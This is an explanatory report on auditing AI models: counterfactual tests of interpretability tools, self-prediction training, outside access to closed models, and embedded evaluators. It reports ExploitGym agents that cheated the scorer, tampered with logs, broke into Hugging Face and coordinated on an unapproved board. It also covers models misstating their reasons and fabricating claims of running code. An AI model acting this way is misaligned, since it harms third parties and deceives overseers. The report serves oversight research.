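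The same kind of reasoning failed on a headline about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma invented a story about secret charity, but not when "Crew" was changed to "Fans". The NLA description of "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor lowered its probability that "Crew" mattered from 0.34 to 0.20, although it did matter. When something is missing from the tool's output, the model may be ignoring it or the tool may have missed it, and the predictor could not tell which.

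Other outputs were misleading. When asked about a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. A reader of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the work, asked whether misleading outputs or missing ones did more damage. The reversals don't settle this, because both kinds of failure can make the predictor more likely to answer "no effect".

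### How much the null result proves

The tools did better at finding planted secrets, where they could succeed by revealing something absent from the prompt, such as the hidden word in the Taboo test. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which of many visible parts mattered.

An activation also records a single run on a single prompt. What the model would do with another prompt depends on its weights too, so a description of one activation may not contain that information. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for this. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty exam questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. A judge read the NLA description of the last square and had to decide whether the square had caused Qwen's mistake. Their improved NLA beat the original on most tests but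 not on this one, and training beyond the first 100 steps didn't help either. They suggest that activations may carry little information about counterfactuals. Or the information may be there, but NLA training may not reward describing it.

The test left out methods that might do better. The researchers barred tools that change the prompt or the activations, including steering, because these could be used to run the experiment itself or something close to it. They also didn't try attribution graphs, which are at least meant to show what influenced what. In Zhong and colleagues' work on hidden rules, gradients helped but circuit tracing didn't, which suggests mixed prospects for such methods. The target models were also modest, and a stronger model may represent its reasons more clearly.

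The researchers stress that this task doesn't require a tool. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can make the edit and look at the answers. This helps outside auditors, because CHIVE itself needs no access to the target's weights and could in principle run on a closed model. Fifteen edits with 30 responses of up to 500 tokens each come to at most 225,000 tokens, or about $5.60 at the $25 per million output tokens that the researchers paid for Opus.

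It can also reveal when a model's written reasoning misstates the cause of its behaviour. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was moved to the end of the list, Qwen picked it in only four of 30 responses.

Interpretability should matter most where nobody can make a clean edit. In a comment on the forum version, a co-author, apparently Marks, gives the example of a model that avoids serious harm because it recognises a test. One could check this by making the scenario more realistic and seeing whether the harm appears, but it is very hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone. He considers CHIVE a fair test on which the tools could have helped, and says the result lowered his view of their usefulness and reliability, though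 he had never expected them to be most valuable on this kind of test.

Developers' safety reports also make claims about what a model represented, which CHIVE didn't test. Anthropic, for example, has interpreted tool outputs as showing that a model knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. But as the blog version of *Would this change your answer?* points out, these claims often reassure or alarm readers because they imply a cause. If a model "viewed a bypass as legitimate", readers will infer that it wouldn't have used one it considered illegitimate. The researchers think tool outputs should count only as "suggestive evidence" for such claims. They add that most of these case studies don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, though that comparison would be easy to include.

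The tools are commonly defended as a way to suggest explanations, which people then check by other means. The researchers examined this using four case studies from the NLA paper, including the replies in Russian and the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models released before that paper and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models gave the NLA's explanation among their first three guesses in at least six of ten tries. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. Still, if a model can already list the likely causes, an auditor mainly needs help choosing between them, and the tools failed to provide that help in the CHIVE test.

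### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Each CHIVE investigation also produces questions with measured answers, which can serve as training data. The researchers showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer correctly. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model carried out its own investigations, so it wasn't just learning from a stronger model.

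Most earlier training of this kind used planted hints, and the models improved only on similar hints. The researchers kept hints out of their training data and used them as a test. In one set, a user gives an opinion on who is to blame in a personal dispute. In the other, a cue such as a professor's supposed view points to one answer of an exam question. The model must judge whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Half of the cases in each set are positive, so the published error rates give these accuracies:

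| Target and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model answered "yes" to nearly everything and the large one answered "no" to nearly everything. After training, the large model still detected only 11 percent of the cases in which the user's opinion had influenced it, though it produced no false positives for this kind of influence. Its AUROC was better than this suggests, so part of the problem is its threshold for answering "yes".

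The training also improved results on new investigations, including ones based on simulated conversations from Petri, the auditing agent. Both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus on every set, and they scored slightly higher than Opus on the unfiltered claims, mainly where the cause was vague. Matching a strong outside reader is useful when no such reader is available, but it is not evidence that the models used information only they had access to. As described earlier, a model trained on another model's behaviour did equally well.

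An open-ended answer to "why did you do that?" would be more useful to an auditor than a yes or no, because it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. The researchers trained models to give such answers, using the investigators' written reports. On the hint sets, the large model's accuracy at saying whether the hint had driven its answer rose from 59 to 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for Opus, but the small model didn't improve. The researchers then gave the explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weaker predictors, but the strongest did worse than with the transcript alone because the explanations were often wrong, though specific and confident.

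*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports better results with a different design. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The first stage of training teaches it to predict the assistant's answers and to spot traits set by a hidden system prompt. The second stage includes questions made with the CHIVE pipeline and lets the observer reason before it answers. On five tests, including sycophancy and reward hacking, the observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 without reasoning. First-stage data alone gave 0.904, so the CHIVE questions can't explain much of the 0.907. With reasoning, the second stage raised the mean from 0.719 to 0.823.

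Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper presents this as evidence of privileged access, in line with Li and colleagues and in contrast to CHIVE. The gap is large, but an outside model with no such training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, so the training may have worked badly on the two larger models. A fairer test would use an outside model that, once trained, scores at least as well as the untrained one.

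The observer training also made the assistant's own answers more accurate when it was asked directly about its behaviour, raising the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892. None of these tests used a model trained to hide an objective, so it is unknown whether an observer would reveal such an objective or learn to hide it too.

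## Outside auditors and the internals of closed models

Most of the tools described so far, including probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), need a model's activations, and the strongest models are closed. When a closed model answers a request, the developer's computers produce activations much like those of an open model, but the user receives only text. Docent and CHIVE can work from that text.

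Developers have long differed in how much access they give outsiders. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven of them in July 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had published the weights of frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published only those of weaker models. OpenAI sold fine-tuning through a public API. Anthropic had given employee-level access to one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems.

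### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic has published detailed white-box findings about its 2026 models, including the replies in Russian from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and the unspoken thoughts about a grader in Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can test the method by running the public NLAs on Gemma and Llama and counting false descriptions. But they can hardly test the findings, because the NLAs for Claude are private and the public never had access to the early versions that replied in Russian.

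If Anthropic published the full transcripts alongside the tools' output, outsiders could at least check how much the transcripts alone reveal. CHIVE found that most such case studies lack this comparison.

OpenAI relies more on behaviour. Its *How we measure alignment* lists three approaches: running fixed tests, observing models in real use, and using AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour. The system cards for GPT-6.2 report fixed tests of whether agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

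OpenAI also compared how models that often reason about being tested behave in tests and in real use. These models respected warnings more often in real use, the opposite of what most people would have expected. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. Outsiders can't repeat this study because they don't have the records of real use.

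### Studying an open model instead

An auditor can study an open-weight model as a stand-in for a closed one. People usually measure the gap between the two in months. If a closed model reaches a certain benchmark score in January and the first open model matches it in July, the lag is six months. When the lag is short, researchers can test a tool on open models nearly as capable as the best closed ones. The open model may still have different faults, because two models can reach the same score after very different training.

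Faults can also change faster than the lag suggests, as evaluation awareness did in Neo Research's tests of Chinese open-weight models. An auditor who judged it a minor problem from the older models would have been wrong by the summer.

Stand-ins are more useful as a source of explanations to test on the closed model. For example, Transluce suggested that o3 made up accounts of running code because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes makes similar claims, so an auditor could keep its earlier reasoning in the conversation and see whether the claims stop. If they did, Transluce's explanation for o3 would be more plausible, though only OpenAI could run the same test on o3. When the suspected cause is in the prompt, the auditor can edit the prompt and test the closed model directly.

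### Running an auditor's code beside the weights

A developer could also let auditors run code on its servers and receive only the results. NNsight and NDIF already offer this for open-weight models, but the approach does not require public weights. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access would work this way.

How well it protects the weights depends on how much data leaves the building. Suppose an auditor runs a probe on 100,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. Taking out one two-byte score per transcript would require 200 kilobytes. Taking out every activation from one layer, at 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, would require 1.6 terabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill about two terabytes at two bytes each. A limit of a few megabytes a day would let the scores through but make it practically impossible to smuggle out the weights.

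A tight limit also makes exploration harder. An auditor who must submit all code in advance would have the same problem as AuditBench's agent, which couldn't choose the inputs for its SAE. A better arrangement would let the auditor choose new inputs after each result and read the output on the developer's premises, and would limit only what they take away.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which began as a pilot in November 2026, comes closest to this for a leading closed model. Goodfire's researchers bring in their own interpretability platform and use it on the internals of OpenAI's models. However, the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI, and other auditors can't send in their own code.

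Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test for hidden behaviours would be easier to offer, because developers already sell fine-tuning.

### When auditors receive only transcripts

Developers can share transcripts without revealing a model's weights, and auditors can search them in bulk with tools such as Docent. Auditors can also run an open-weight model on the transcripts and probe its activations, as *AgentDecept* did. But many developers remove the model's reasoning from transcripts before outsiders see them.

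How transcripts are chosen for disclosure matters as much as the tools. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts show an agent hiding something. If the developer discloses 500 at random, there is about a 40 percent chance that they include at least one of the 10. If the developer chooses which 500 to disclose, the auditor can't calculate this chance.

### Six days with the Hugging Face transcripts

The best-known outside investigation of a closed model so far relied heavily on transcripts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep them apart, but they shared plans on an unapproved message board.

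OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt, working under contract to METR, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of the report's opening. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had at first offered two days, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

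About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages (noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*), far too many for the three investigators to read in six days. If each had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message and no time for the agents' transcripts. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the report warns have much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the output of the AI agents doing the analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

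Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack. At least one refused after reasoning that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets.

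The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The motive affects what OpenAI should fix, because storing the solutions more securely would prevent attacks aimed at stealing them but not attacks aimed at deceiving the scorer.

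The conclusion about motive is less certain than the account of events, because it depends on what the agents wrote. The record was also unreliable. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, meaning they did not show what had really happened. The investigators may have missed other spoofed transcripts.

Activations could have added some evidence, even if OpenAI didn't save them during the incident, because anyone with the weights can recompute them by feeding the transcript back in as a prompt. Investigators could then ask, after each step, whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and apply a probe like those of Hollinsworth and colleagues. But if the transcript were spoofed, the activations would be for the false text. In the CHIVE tests, reading activations also didn't help anyone predict what had caused a behaviour.

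Repeating the exercise with the scoring program's code openly available to the agents would better test their motive. If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, they should have much less reason to attack an outside company. The repeat would require the original models, the test environment and a lot of computing time, which are hard to arrange in six days.

METR has asked companies to log all such incidents and examine the worst ones for the motives behind them and the training that produced those motives. Some readers were angrier about the terms of the investigation than about its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash. The report does state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important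 to the report's conclusions.

### Embedded evaluators, from pledge to pilot

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. An embedded evaluator can in principle follow a model through training, ask staff about their concerns, and examine evidence that the company would never share outside.

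OpenAI had already tried a version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two evaluators could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and had to use OpenAI's devices on the premises (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

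Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

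METR is a more independent choice. By mid-October, Anthropic had agreed to give six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a whole AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. The seven seconds per message in the Hugging Face case suggest he has a point, though six people with months can do much more than three with six days.

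OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms and criticises them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo Research.

| Assessor | What it can examine at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
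| Apollo Research | selected models and checkpoints, training data, code, reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning | agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | one training run |
| Transluce | a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected internal alignment tests | no published results on internal-only models |
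| Goodfire | model internals, mainly during training runs | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Assessors can prompt them and compare the answers to find when a behaviour appeared. This is much more access than the public has, but it is still black-box. Of the four assessors, only Goodfire has a task that centres on activations. People also question its independence the most, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

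Transluce describes its terms most fully, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, using some of its own tools. It accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and can redact confidential information from the report, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

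Most of the criticism concerns assessors' limited access to employees. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that the field has no standards for this yet.

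Employees may hesitate anyway. OpenAI dismissed three of them in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information, and two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo has to judge four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the audit's scope to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access, that it covered the company's largest training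 run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

So outsiders can't tell how serious the restriction is. The access Apollo needs depends on the claim it is checking. Records of one training run could reveal whether that run rewarded subversion, but showing that no model attempted subversion during internal use would require a broad sample of that use. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) at least secures Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly.

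### What the rules require

All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House in September. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The pledge doesn't specify the level of access, so it gives nobody a right to weights or activations. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping this promise (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), and three of the four do not focus on activations.

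Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer complies with the law when the developer's documents don't settle the question. The Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

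The article doesn't mention weights or activations. "Other suitable technical means" could well include a session in which an expert runs a probe on the developer's servers, but the Commission would have to justify needing one. The right belongs to the Commission, so an outside auditor gets access through it only if the Commission appoints them.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific about independent evaluators. After releasing a model, signatories should give some evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API. The version with the fewest safeguards is valuable because refusals can hide what a model can do, but evaluators can't run an SAE through an API that returns only text.

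A lawsuit can expose more of a company's records than any of these agreements, because a court can order the company to produce documents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its systems.

### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access mainly because nobody can try enough inputs to find rare failures and planted triggers. Later experiments support a narrower claim. White-box tools rarely improved on good questioning, though an NLA helped in the reward-model game, and limited fine-tuning exposed behaviours that prompting attacks had missed.

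Training data may be more useful to an auditor than activations. Some agents in the reward-model game quickly found the planted documents by searching the training data, and Anthropic's researchers used it to support their explanation of why Claude replied in Russian. An auditor with activations but no training data could have suspected the same cause but could not have confirmed it.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at the same time. That ban would be a serious constraint in a field with so few qualified people, and METR is already assessing both companies.

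Stealing the weights is the most dangerous kind of theft, because a thief could run the whole model and remove its safeguards. This is a good reason not to give auditors copies, but a weak reason to stop them from running their code on the developer's own machines. Misuse is a greater concern when findings are published, because a report that explained exactly how to get past a monitor would help attackers. It makes sense to delay or shorten that part until the developer has fixed the flaw.

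Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the training data and methods an auditor most needs to see are also what a competitor would most like to have. Redactions can therefore remove the evidence for a finding even when nobody means to hide it. At least one existing contract, which Reuters has seen, can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, while it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

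Apollo's agreement is an attempt at a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. It can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers would know that evidence is missing, though they would still have to take Apollo's word for what it showed.
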